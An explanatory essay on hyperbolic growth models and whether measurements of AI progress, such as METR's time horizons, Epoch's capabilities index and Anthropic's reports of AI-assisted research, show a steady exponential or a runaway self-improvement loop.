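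*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* fits a new population curve that comes close to the old singularity but peaks in 2030 and then declines. The United Nations, which models births and deaths separately, expects the peak in the 2080s. The paper uses the UN's population records but not its reasoning about fertility, so the 2030 date deserves some of the caution that von Foerster's did.

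The date of a fitted asymptote also depends on which data one tries hardest to match. *Hominid evolution* (2010) argues that von Foerster paid too much attention to the population figures of his own time, and that a somewhat later date fits both the Middle Ages and recent decades better.

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola from a more general equation, in which a population of size *y* makes each person more productive by a factor of exp(*Ky*), where *K* is the strength of the feedback. If *Ky* is small, the factor is approximately 1 + *Ky*, and the solution goes to infinity at a finite date. The paper points out that this approximation fails near that date, because *y* is then large. The full equation still goes to infinity, because exp(*Ky*) is always larger than 1 + *Ky* and would make growth even faster. The curve comes down only if the feedback weakens,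 as it did when people began having smaller families.

### Singularities in the economy and in evolution

Economic output once followed an even steeper curve than population. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports that a hyperbola with a squared denominator, 1/(*T* − *t*)², fits estimates of world output from the year 1 to 1973 almost perfectly. Total output is population multiplied by output per person, so if both grow hyperbolically, their product has a squared denominator. But the output figures for the first 1,500 years are rough reconstructions at long intervals, which makes the close fit weaker evidence than it seems. The fit also ends in 1973, shortly before population stopped following its own curve. World output has grown by roughly 3 per cent a year since then, with no sign of the acceleration the formula requires.

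Some of these curves have seemed to predict real events. One study dated a singularity in output per person to 2005, three years before the financial crisis. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024), which examines hyperbolic trends in the history of life, describes this as a coincidence. If researchers fit enough curves to enough data, some of the dates will fall near important events by chance.

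According to the same paper, the discrete versions of these models, which move forward in steps, have no singularity. Births and new species take time, so a model with steps describes them better. Ord likewise found no singularity when AI development proceeds in rounds of a fixed length.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus looked in economic statistics for signs that rapid progress in computing was about to make growth explode, rather than extending a curve to its asymptote. These signs would include accelerating productivity and a growing share of income going to the owners of capital. Such an explosion depends on whether information can easily replace ordinary inputs such as labour and materials. If it cannot, shortages of those inputs will limit growth however cheap computing becomes. Taken together, his tests suggested that a singularity was not near.

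This method is better than fitting a hyperbola because it tests the mechanism and can give a warning before the curve turns upwards. Its weakness is that nearly all of Nordhaus's data predate AI systems that could do much office work or research, so the answer could change if machines became good substitutes for workers.

### Can early data reveal a ceiling?

The population curve failed because growth slowed, and any exponential in technology could fail in the same way. The data would give little warning, because the standard S-curve, the logistic, is at first almost identical to an exponential. The percentage by which it falls below that exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. At 1 per cent of the ceiling it is 1 per cent below the exponential, at 10 per cent it is 10 per cent below, and halfway up it is half as high.

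If someone can measure a technology's performance to within 10 per cent, they can detect its ceiling once performance reaches a tenth of that ceiling. Exponential growth would then need only 3.3 more doublings to reach the ceiling, which would take less than seven years with a doubling time of two years. If the measurements could be wrong by a factor of three, like some of those for early calculators, the ceiling would be undetectable until performance reached two-thirds of it.

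Kurzweil expects each technology to follow an S-curve, so his forecast of continued growth depends on a new technology taking over when the old one levels off. In 2001 he counted at least four such transitions in computing. He predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would come next, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes.

Other researchers have made the same argument with more data. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites many studies in which technologies improved at a roughly constant percentage rate over long periods. On this view, S-curves are short stretches of a noisy exponential. The paper mentions a chip-printing method whose performance seemed to flatten, but only temporarily. *What Next?*, a 1999 list of research goals for computing, likewise said that the industry had kept doubling for a century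 by "inventing its way around each successive barrier". It also describes progress as apparently accelerating, which fits the shrinking doubling times that Kurzweil and Nagy's group found, but the studies cited in the 2020 paper support a steady exponential.

One objection is that researchers choose which technologies to join into a single line, usually after the replacement has succeeded. Broderick complained about this when he accused Stine of treating several histories as one. Stine's curve, which tracks the record for human speed, is the clearest counterexample to Kurzweil's argument. By 1961 a new technology had taken over the record five times, compared with four in Kurzweil's count for computing, yet the record has barely moved since the Apollo flights.

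Rising costs are another problem. Nagy and his colleagues quote an estimate that the price of a chip factory doubles every three years, so a new method might be too expensive for anyone to adopt.

The handover after 2001 also differed from Kurzweil's forecast. The industry turned to GPUs, which do many simple calculations at once, and later to chips that work with shorter numbers, rather than to the nanotubes he expected. Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that the gains from shorter numbers can continue. Going from 16 bits to 4 takes two halvings, and two more leave a single bit.

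In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil wrote that before extending even a proper exponential, one must make sure that the technologies to support it are available "and will not saturate". The rule is sensible, but it makes the forecast depend on knowing the next technology, which cannot be inferred from the curve.

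## Do measurements of AI progress show a steady exponential or a runaway loop?

So far, the measurements fit an exponential that has become steeper at least once. AI began to improve faster in 2024. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, progress probably sped up again in late 2025, and AI's help with the research seems to be the main reason it has stayed fast. In a runaway loop, each improvement would shorten the wait for the next. The data are still too noisy, and cover too short a time, to show whether that will happen.

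### How to tell the cases apart

A steady exponential and a runaway both bend upwards on an ordinary plot, so the bend can't distinguish them. On a logarithmic plot, a change of slope shows that the growth rate has changed, but a single change is not a runaway. If a company doubles its research staff and the doubling time for its AI progress falls from six months to three and stays there, the plot has two straight stretches with a corner between them. In a runaway, the doubling time keeps falling, so the line keeps curving upwards.

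The table compares three imaginary capabilities. The first doubles every six months. The second doubles twice at that pace, then every three months. For the third, each doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before.

| Doublings completed | Steady exponential | One step up | Runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | month 12 | month 12 | month 10.8 |
| 4 | month 24 | month 18 | month 17.7 |
| 6 | month 36 | month 24 | month 22.1 |
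| 8 | month 48 | month 30 | month 25.0 |
| 10 | month 60 | month 36 | month 26.8 |
| Infinitely many | never | never | month 30 |

The last two columns are only nine days apart after four doublings, but nine months apart after ten. Someone with a year and a half of data could easily see that growth had sped up, but would have little chance of telling a step from a runaway.

A measure's growth rate can keep rising without the measure ever reaching infinity. Ord describes a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continues, the measure follows e^(0.05*t*²), which is finite at every date. He adds that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out a singularity, since the outcome also depends on growth outside that period.

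A curve alone can't show that AI progress is a runaway loop, because doubling times can shrink for more than one reason. Companies may be spending more each year, which stops when they run out of money, or better AI may be doing better research on AI, as in Good's loop. To identify the cause, we also need evidence about how the research is done.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known curve comes from METR, a non-profit organization in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced its measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where a task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the calculation has four steps:

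1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. The model attempts each task six times, and METR scores the results, mostly automatically.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success for each length of task.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

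The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and the model usually finishes faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks varies widely. OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length every time and failed another third every time.

In the original paper of March 2025, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the pace might have picked up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the measurement with 228 tasks instead of 170:

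| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time gets shorter down each column, as it would in a runaway, but a single increase in the growth rate around the beginning of 2024 would produce much the same pattern because the three periods overlap. The figure for all years would mix slow growth with fast, the figure since 2023 would include less of the slow growth, and the figure since 2024 would include none. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Changing the tasks cut the latest figure by 20 days, although most of the models were the same.

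It is better to compare periods that don't overlap. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives rounded horizons for several leading models, from which one can work out the average doubling time between each model and the next:

| Model | Release | Horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
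| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

The doubling times still shrink, but neither end of the series is reliable. METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the true horizon was 5 hours, the last doubling time was about eight months, and growth would have slowed sharply. If it was 66 hours, the doubling time was about six weeks.

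The time-horizon scale is also uneven at the short end. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those that take a person 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models made the easier gain between GPT-4 and o1, so their progress in those years was slower than the horizons suggest. This makes the later speed-up more impressive, but it also means that an average growth rate starting in 2023 or early 2024 partly reflects the easier gain.

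In May 2026, when METR published its first result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it added a warning that its values above 16 hours are unreliable. A test can find the upper limit of a model's ability only if it includes tasks the model fails, and Opus 4.6 could already solve some of the hardest. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of these and relied on estimates for the rest.

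Doubling times have not kept falling in the most recent measurements. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time of METR's 80 per cent horizon at 4.2 months, or about 128 days. This horizon is the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. It is a stricter measure than the 50 per cent horizon, though METR has found similar trends for both. The new doubling time is longer than the 89 days in the January table, whereas in a runaway loop it should have been shorter.

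METR also compared an exponential with a hyperbola, and the exponential fitted much better. That comparison covers models only up to March 2025, so it is weak evidence about anything that began later.

METR has since added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned in their title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. This weakness is a serious obstacle to a runaway loop, because AI research requires deciding which experiments are worth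 running.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that METR timed too few people and chose them in a biased way. These are good reasons to doubt any particular horizon length. They matter less for the growth rate, unless the bias differs between short and long tasks, as Fithian's result suggests it might.

Even a horizon that went to infinity would not prove that a runaway had happened. Ord compares the horizon to the average time between a machine's failures. If the chance of failure per hour falls from 4 per cent to 3, 2, 1 and finally zero, the average time between failures rises from 25 hours to 33, 50, 100 and finally infinity. That rise is a hyperbola, but the machine has only become steadily more reliable at one kind of work. Ord points out that such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

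### One step in Epoch's index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single score. Naam explains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the index's design reflects exponential growth in capability. Exponential growth should therefore appear as a straight line on an ordinary plot of the index, and a runaway as a line that curves upwards.

According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch later put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so growth sped up once and then stayed steady.

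The index and the time horizons agree well. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every four months. Before April 2024 the index rose by about 8 points a year, which implies a doubling every seven and a half months. Both doubling times are close to those METR's data suggest. But the rule comes from models that appear in both series, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

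### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most direct evidence on the loop comes from Anthropic, and much of it is self-reported. In September 2026 the company announced that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and the percentages come from ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

Claude's share of the work can grow much faster than the pace of research. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The share also cannot keep doubling, since two more doublings would take it past 100 per cent. However, the share leaves out the help Claude gives with work led by people, which might matter more.

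Anthropic also says its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, entered this figure into several economic models, and in all of them the effective output of Anthropic's researchers more than doubled. He assumed the new code was as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

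Staff give even higher figures for themselves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. These answers came from informal polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. If they were reliable, the increase would be a striking sign of a runaway, though a person who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

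In November, METR reported the results of an outside check, after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the report at length and gives its main findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's version of Epoch's index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

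METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. This eases a doubt Todd raised in May, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Mythos might owe its strength to an unusually large increase in computing power that Anthropic could not sustain. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the present speed-up to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stressed that this number was very uncertain. It also thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

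This is the best evidence so far that the loop has begun to work, but the trend line bends only once. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says that it suddenly becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. Successive estimates of the speed-up have risen from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in the documentation for Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 in METR's report, as they would if progress were still accelerating. But the last increase came from adding unreleased models to the data, and all three estimates lie within METR's margin of error.

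Anthropic's line became steeper while Epoch's did not, but the two lines cover different models. Epoch tracks the best publicly known model from any company, whereas METR included three internal models stronger than anything Anthropic had released. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, which would not move the overall frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

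Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of its research progress. In August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November report and thought they had. The public numbers are consistent with both views. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, just short of the threshold. But the upper end of METR's range is well above it.

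Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything from the report, and it took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that publishing what drives the speed-up might help others go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was accelerating the research but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

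METR also gave reasons why its estimate might be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, so the speed-up may look larger than it is. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR saw no shortage of computing, data or new ideas that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though its view of these limits had changed several times during the investigation.

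A small experiment had less dramatic results. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model fastest, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt to improve on the record from March 2026. The best two made training about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster. METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 on each 1 per cent improvement, so they would have achieved about 4 per cent with the same budget.

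That estimate is rough, and it averages over the whole history of the contest. Human work on the next 1 per cent may cost more now that the easy improvements are gone. Still, a runaway loop depends on this kind of work, and on this test people were the better investment for all but small budgets.

### Shorter horizons in real work

Naam thinks the standard curves exaggerate both how capable AI is and how fast it is improving. He relies on data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI, so these figures are also self-reported. AI succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after he adjusted for faulty tools and impossible requests, and about nine minutes long at Google. Estimates based on METR's tasks were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

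Part of the difference comes from how METR times its tasks. Its testers are new to each problem, whereas a company's researchers know their own code and might need a fraction of the time. Real work also involves unclear goals and other people. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the gap stayed constant, AI performance on real work would follow the same curve as the benchmark, some 20 months behind.

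Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is widening. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart. If that continues, the benchmark curves are a poor guide to how much AI can contribute to research, and a runaway is further off than they suggest. But four months is a short time, and the tasks vary from month to month. Researchers may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hold down its success rate.

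### Claims that the singularity has begun

The most prominent claim came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In the same essay he described technological progress as one smooth curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is what Kurzweil means by "singularity", and a steady exponential satisfies it. But such a curve looks the same from every point, so its shape cannot be evidence that anything started in 2025. Altman also called the help that AI was giving researchers a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which is closer to Good's loop. The measurements available at the time could not distinguish such a loop from ordinary exponential growth.

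In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes his appeal to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

Whether Amodei is right depends on what counts as recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term even when people still do almost all the work, and on that definition METR's report supports Amodei, at least for his own company. The Indian Express reserves it for an AI that designs and develops its successor without human help. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, so the company has not reached that stage. According to thezvi, a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less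 than a year away, but this assumes a continuing acceleration that the data cannot yet confirm.

Elon Musk wrote on X in January 2026 that "We have entered the Singularity". It is unclear from that sentence whether he meant a new kind of mind, a self-improving loop or just very fast progress, so the claim can't be tested against any measurement.

Kurzweil still expects the singularity in 2045. That date depends on computing power reaching a certain level, so it does not require a runaway loop.
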